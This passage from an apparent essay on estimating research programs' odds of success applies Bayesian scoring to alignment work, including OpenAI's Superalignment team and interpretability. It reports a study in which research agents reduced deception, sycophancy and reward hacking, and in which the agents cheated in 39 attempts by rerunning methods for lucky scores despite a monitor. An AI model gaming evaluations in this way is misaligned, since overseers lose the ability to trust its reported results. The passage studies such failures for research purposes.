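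Different groups of programs can have different weights. *hdbayes* (2025) introduces software for this kind of analysis that lets the user set a weight for each historical data set. Suppose a funder finds 4 past programs very similar to the new one, of which 1 succeeded, and 20 looser matches, of which 12 succeeded. Starting from a uniform prior, counting all 24 at full weight gives a mean of 54%, and using only the close matches gives 33%. Giving the close matches full weight and the others a weight of 0.25 results in 4 successes in 9 effective cases and a mean of 45%.

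Choosing the weight is the hard part. Medical statisticians who borrow results from earlier trials can estimate the weight by comparing those results with data from the new trial. However, *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this method can discard the old data completely but can never count them in full, even if old and new agree. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) proposes a rule that does give the old data full weight when they agree with the new.

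A funder with no finished programs of the new kind to compare with the old ones has to set the weight by judgment. One way is to ask how many old programs' results one would trade for the result of one finished program like the one under consideration. If the answer is four, each old program gets a weight of 0.25. People will give different answers, and a funder can ask several of them before anyone calculates a mean.

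### When one number is enough

A single number is enough when the funder has settled on one question and the documents leave little doubt about the verdicts. The width of the curve should be reported with it, because 37.5% from six programs is much weaker evidence than 37.5% from six hundred.

If reasonable scorers would reach different verdicts, the scorer should give a range. For meeting the original goal on time, the estimate from the six programs ranges from 25% to 75%, and is 37.5% under the table's verdicts. This range reflects only disagreement about the past, not the additional uncertainty from having just six cases. Combining the two into one wide interval would hide the fact that they require different work to reduce. A week in an archive might settle some verdicts, but reducing the uncertainty from the small sample would require more programs.

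Averaging the four columns of the table would be a mistake, because the result, 56%, doesn't answer any question a funder has. Averaging makes sense only between competing answers to the same question. For example, a scorer who is 70% confident in the strict reading of the first column (2 of 6) and 30% confident in the generous one (5 of 6) can combine them as 0.7 × 37.5% + 0.3 × 75%, or about 49%. Davidson did something similar with different versions of his model, using weights he said he had set by intuition. He published a central estimate of 8%, with a low-end figure of 1% and a high-end figure of 18%.

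The range is often enough for a decision. If a grant is worth making whenever the chance of success exceeds 20%, it is worth making at every estimate from 25% to 75%, and the funder doesn't need to settle how to score the Human Brain Project. If the threshold is 50%, the decision depends on the scoring, and the funder should say so and look for more relevant cases before relying on the record.

### Choosing the rule before seeing the result

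A scorer with the six-program table can choose among four columns, three weights (1, 0.5 and 0.25) and two starting curves (the flat one and the Jeffreys prior) without changing any verdict. That makes 24 possible priors, ranging from 36% to 79%. Someone who tries several and keeps the one they like best may not notice the bias, because each choice is defensible on its own.

The coding procedure for original goals already requires coders to lock their records before they read about outcomes. The calculation needs the same treatment. Before any outcomes are in the file, the scorer should write down:

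- the question that the prior has to answer
- the rule for late, partial and doubtful results
- the starting curve, and the weight for each group of programs
- which figure will be the main one, and which alternatives will appear beside it.

This works well for obscure programs but badly for famous ones, since nobody can choose a rule for Apollo without knowing that it reached the Moon. One remedy is to split the programs in half at random, work out the rule on the first half, and apply it unchanged to the second. Another is to have the rule written by someone who doesn't know which programs are on the list. If there are too few cases to split, the scorer can still publish every column so that readers can see the results of the other choices.

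Sometimes a rule turns out to be bad. The strict rule gives the Manhattan Project, which missed its date by about two weeks, the same mark as a program that never delivered anything. A scorer might reasonably let programs overrun their planned time by 10%, or about three months for a program approved at the end of 1942 and due by the middle of 1945. The Manhattan Project would then count as on time, and the mean for the first column would rise from 37.5% to 50%. If the scorer had written the allowance down in advance, they should report 50%. If they thought of it only after seeing which program it would help, they should publish both figures and explain the change.

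## Scoring alignment research programs

Most of the programs in the earlier examples ended years ago and have documented goals, whereas most alignment work is still under way and few of the people doing it have said what would count as finishing.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team to align superintelligence, by which it meant AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains nearly everything needed to score the program.

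| Entry | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|
| Result | Solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" |
| Standard | Evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community |
| Deadline | Four years, so July 2027 |
| Date of commitment | 5 July 2023 |
| Resources | 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over the four years |

The plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run many copies of it to work out how to align stronger systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) that he would want such a system to do 99% or 99.9% of the research tasks.

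OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten of the 48 months. About six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Because OpenAI made the pledge to the problem and not only to this team, a defender could also try to count alignment work elsewhere in the company. Promises of resources, like promises of results, therefore need a written standard for judging whether they were kept.

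The team missed its goal and its funder cancelled it, so it counts as a failure in an estimate of how often such teams achieve their goals. Its record is much weaker evidence of whether the research plan would have worked, because the team had less than a quarter of the planned time and, by these accounts, far less computing power than OpenAI had promised.

The alignment problem needs its own entry, which stays open until July 2027. Nobody had solved it by September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, was more optimistic than he had ever been in *Alignment is not solved*, written in early 2026, but he still called aligning systems whose actions people can't understand an unsolved problem. Both men work for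 companies that would benefit from claiming success, which makes their denials more believable.

The standard could still be hard to apply in 2027, because the "machine learning and safety community" has no membership list and holds no votes. Its members already disagree about how far along the work is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers think the field is most of the way there. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current models pretty well aligned but did not consider the problem solved. A scorer could name a panel now and decide what share of its members must be convinced.

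The team did leave something behind. In December 2023 it published experiments on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. It measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model).

Leike lists this measure among those that have made alignment research progress measurable. In 2026, researchers reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the same problem. A scorer can count the measure as a gain from work that missed its goal, but Anthropic's later results don't change the team's own verdict to success.

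Progress toward the automated researcher is harder to judge. Leike wrote that Anthropic's model Claude was producing almost all of his colleagues' research code. He also mentioned an informal poll from around November 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team with 75% of its people and the tools does as much as a full team without them, the tools multiply each person's output by 1/0.75, or about 1.3. Automating 99% of a researcher's tasks, if all the tasks took equally long, would multiply it by up to 100. The tools were far from that level at the time of the poll, though they have improved since.

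OpenAI now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says the system could also do alignment research. Judging the 2023 goal by that date would extend its original deadline by eight months.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer neural networks by using their internal numbers to work out what algorithms they have learned. Chris Olah and colleagues set out the approach in a series of articles that began in 2020. The field never agreed on a deadline or on how much of a network researchers had to explain, so a scorer would have to leave both entries blank.

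In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the full version of this aim. In March it published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's activity into recognisable concepts. In December Neel Nanda, the team's leader, and his colleagues described a more pragmatic approach. They would start from a concrete safety problem, use whatever partial understanding helped, and measure their progress on tasks that resembled that problem.

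The timing casts doubt on whether this revision was justified. The team had evidence that its old methods were struggling, which is a good reason to change, but by December it had already been working in the new way for some months. A scorer would want a plan dated before the new approach produced its first results. A funder who wanted safer AI products would probably accept that the new goal serves the same purpose, but one who wanted assurance that a model had no hidden aims would not, because partial tools can miss them. The new goal is also almost certainly easier, since experts in 2020 would surely have thought a team more likely to build some useful tools than to explain a whole network.

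Even if the timing holds up, the success rate should therefore include only the verdict on the original goal, which this team stopped pursuing in 2025. The switch may well have been wise, but other people are still working on the ambitious version. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of it within days of Nanda's post, arguing that claims that it had failed were exaggerated. The entry for the problem stays open as long as people like Gao have funding to pursue it.

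In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal differs from reverse-engineering a network, and Anthropic could reach either one without the other. Two coders could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had met the 2027 goal, because "by 2027" could mean the first day of the year or the last, and "most" depends on a list of problems that doesn't exist. "Most" also ignores severity, so a company could detect many minor faults and still miss a serious one.

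Outsiders could make the aim testable by training known problems into a set of models and counting how many of those problems Anthropic's researchers find. This test would leave out problems that nobody knows to plant, so a high score would be weaker evidence of success than it seemed.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the most widely used product of alignment research. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs tasks that are hard to specify in code. By 2023 it was a standard part of building a chatbot.

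The method succeeded at teaching such tasks but not at aligning superintelligence, because it relies on people being able to judge what the system has done. OpenAI gave this limitation as a reason for starting the Superalignment team.

It is harder to settle whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would have been developed anyway. In January 2023, Christiano wrote that he thought RLHF mattered less to products than people assumed, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it. He still defended the work, because researchers needed a basic method in place before they could study harder problems. Critics replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible as a product, and that ChatGPT had drawn money and competitors into AI and left less time for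 safety research.

The history gives some support to Christiano's claim that others would have done the same work. Other researchers had been training software on human ratings since the late 2000s, and companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. His testimony still calls for caution because, although giving up credit makes him more believable, the claim also lets him escape blame for speeding up AI development.

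How much credit and blame Christiano's team deserves for RLHF depends on how much sooner the team introduced it than somebody else would have. If the difference was a few months, the team did little for alignment and little to hasten dangerous systems, but if it was years, both effects could be large, and the harm could outweigh the benefit. A scorer should record that the method did what it was designed to do and ask independent experts for a range of dates by which it would otherwise have appeared.

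Pachocki thinks alignment advances are often tied to general AI progress, and he names RLHF and the monitoring of models' written reasoning as two that were closely tied to it. If he is right, commercial labs would probably have produced many of alignment's best-known successes eventually, and the programs that make the most difference may be ones whose results can't be sold.

### Automated researchers and ten chosen failures

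Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can do a well-defined part of alignment research. They chose ten bad behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

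Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed. Each kind of failure had three to five benchmarks, and they combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would get zero overall. This is a sensible way to prevent strong results on some benchmarks from obscuring a weak result on another.

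The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, so the number of successes depends on the threshold a scorer chooses.

| Standard | Failures that meet it |
|---|---|
| Top method beats the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw | 10 of 10 |
| Best method closes at least half of the gap | 6 of 10 |
| Best method closes at least three quarters of the gap | 3 of 10 |
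| Best method closes at least 90% of the gap | 1 of 10 |

The study aimed to reduce each failure, so 10 of 10 is the right score against its own goal. The evidence for that score is fairly strong, because the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and the trained models did better in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns.

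The comparison with people is less convincing. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so chance alone would raise it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as direct.

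Ten successes in ten cases give a mean of 92% under the Beta formula with a flat prior, but that can't be the chance of solving the next alignment problem. Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had public benchmarks, so the ten are a sample of measurable problems, and one research set-up tackled all of them. They warn that the results may not extend to open-ended work that people find hard to supervise, and that the agents have nothing to improve on when nobody has noticed a failure yet. They also didn't test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks. Pachocki describes that weakness in one of the main approaches to alignment, where a model trained to reach very hard objectives can learn to compromise its good intentions.

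An early trial on a much stronger model has the same limits. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been improving its score on those same audits, while Anthropic's full training had to cover much more.

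The study is a good model for keeping records. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and the system froze the text before anyone saw a result. A separate monitor rejected methods whose code didn't match the description. Even so, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun a method to get a higher score by chance, which is the same trick as trying several scoring rules and keeping the best result.

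### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met a goal on time, a judgment it made itself. The goal concerned AI research in general, not alignment alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* gives the first public version, from October 2025, which was to have, by September 2026, a system with the abilities of a research intern that would significantly accelerate human research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that "We may totally fail at this goal".

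Pachocki later gave a narrower definition. He wanted a system that could take on tasks that would occupy a person for a few days, according to Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*, which relays his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, adding that the tasks are well defined and that people direct the work. The company said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements."

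The narrower definition dates from months before the verdict, so OpenAI didn't invent it to fit the result. But it doesn't specify what share of such tasks the system must complete or how much help it may have. OpenAI reported that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't refute the claim, but these tasks are shorter than the ones in the goal. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rates exclude tasks whose outcome it labeled uncertain.

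The October version is harder to confirm because it was about speeding up research. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But they also had much more computing power. OpenAI warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as these figures had increased.

Press coverage shows why a scorer should go back to the original document. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported this as more than three days of research output for each human day. An agent can spend hours on something that fails, so running time doesn't measure output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents rather than the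 number of researchers they could replace.

The right entry for now is "claimed by the program, on time, not independently confirmed". The claim is more believable because OpenAI was open about the help humans gave. An outside group could check it by drawing 50 tasks of the right length from the researchers' own lists and agreeing on a pass mark. The work would then be graded by people who don't know which results came from agents.

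### How much of alignment is done?

In 2026 a contributor to the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss their work, guessed that the field might be 10% to 20% done. The contributor drew on a survey of recent progress and a comparison with older technologies, for which AI chatbots gave rough estimates of effort.

| Field | Estimated effort, in person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
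| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600 to 27,000, with a middle value of about 10,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million |

The contributor thought alignment looked harder than making steam engines safe and probably easier than Apollo. This is useful as an opinion, but nobody could show it was wrong. If the percentage means the share of the necessary effort already made, the middle estimate of past effort implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Across the full range of estimates, the total could be from 18,000 to 270,000.

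The percentage could also mean the share of problems solved or the share of danger removed, and these can differ widely. If alignment is like the health ministry's disease, where most of the value comes only past a threshold, solving 20% of the problems might remove almost none of the danger. The standard that alignment must meet may also be rising. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. On that view, the field could solve problems every year and still fall further behind what the stakes require.

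To make such a figure checkable, its author would need to publish:

- what the percentage is a share of
- a list of the parts, with a weight for each
- a test that shows when each part is done
- the figure that the same method should give at a later date.

The last item matters most. If the percentage measures effort and the field's total effort to date doubles every three years (an invented rate), a field that is 10% to 20% done now should be 20% to 40% done in three years and finished in about seven to ten. If the same author still said 10% to 20% three years later, either the remaining work had grown or the first guess was too high. A second person could apply the list without seeing the first person's answer, and readers could use the size of their disagreement to judge how seriously to take either number.

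Until a field agrees on a list like this, a scorer shouldn't turn the percentage into partial credit. It is safer to record the specific things people can now do, such as the ten reductions in Chen and colleagues' study, and leave the wider problem marked unsolved.

### A record to complete before a program starts

Most of the difficulties in these five cases would have been smaller if someone had filled in one page at the start. In the invented example on the right of the table, a team of twelve wants $12 million to develop a method for finding hidden aims in AI models.

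| Entry | What to write down | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result, in one sentence, and what it is for | A method that finds hidden aims in language models, so that companies can check a model before release |
| Standard | A test that the program could fail | Outsiders prepare 40 models and train a hidden aim into 20 of them. In a single attempt, the method finds at least 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags at most 2 of the others |
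| Deadline | The start date and a day on which the program has either met the goal or missed it | Start on 1 January 2027, finish by 31 December 2030 |
| Success ladder | Levels of achievement, with the goal marked | 1: finds aims that the team trained into small models. 2: finds aims that outsiders trained into small models. 3 (the goal): meets the standard on models as capable as the best freely available one in January 2030. 4: does so on models trained to evade the method |
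| Judge | Someone who gains nothing from either verdict | A university group that the funder pays in advance, whatever it decides |
| Rivals | Everyone pursuing the same goal on the start date, and their chances | Four smaller groups, each with a 10% chance by the deadline |
| Revision rule | What happens if the goal changes | The team publishes any new goal before testing it. The judge scores both goals, but only the original counts as meeting the goal |

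The words "in a single attempt" matter because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A method that finds 80% of hidden aims on average has about a 21% chance of finding at least 18 out of 20 in one attempt. If the team could try five times on fresh sets of models and report the best result, the chance would rise to 68%.

To derive the prior, the funder looks for finished programs and finds 30, again invented. Eight are close matches with independent tests, and 2 of them met their goals. The other 22 are looser matches. Ten of those claimed success, but outside judges confirmed only 6. Programs that lost their funding count as failures, as the Superalignment team would. The funder gives the close matches full weight and the others a weight of 0.25, and starts from half an imaginary success and two imaginary failures:

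successes = 0.5 + 2 + (0.25 × 6) = 4

failures = 2 + 6 + (0.25 × 16) = 12

prior = 4 / (4 + 12) = 25%.

With so few cases, the 95% range is about 8% to 48%. Accepting all ten claims of success would have raised the prior to 31%.

The 25% is the chance that this team meets its goal. To estimate the chance that anyone does, the funder has to include the rivals. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of the four rivals produces the method is 34% (1 − 0.9^4). Adding the new team raises the chance of success to 51%, so the grant adds about 16 percentage points, and less if the groups share an obstacle that could stop them all.

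The ladder covers the case where the team misses its goal. Of the six closely matching past programs that missed their goals, three still reached something like level 2. With a uniform prior, that gives the team a 50% chance of reaching level 2 if it misses. Since the chance of a miss is 75%, the team has about a 38% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of missing its goal but still producing a method that finds aims outsiders have hidden in small models.
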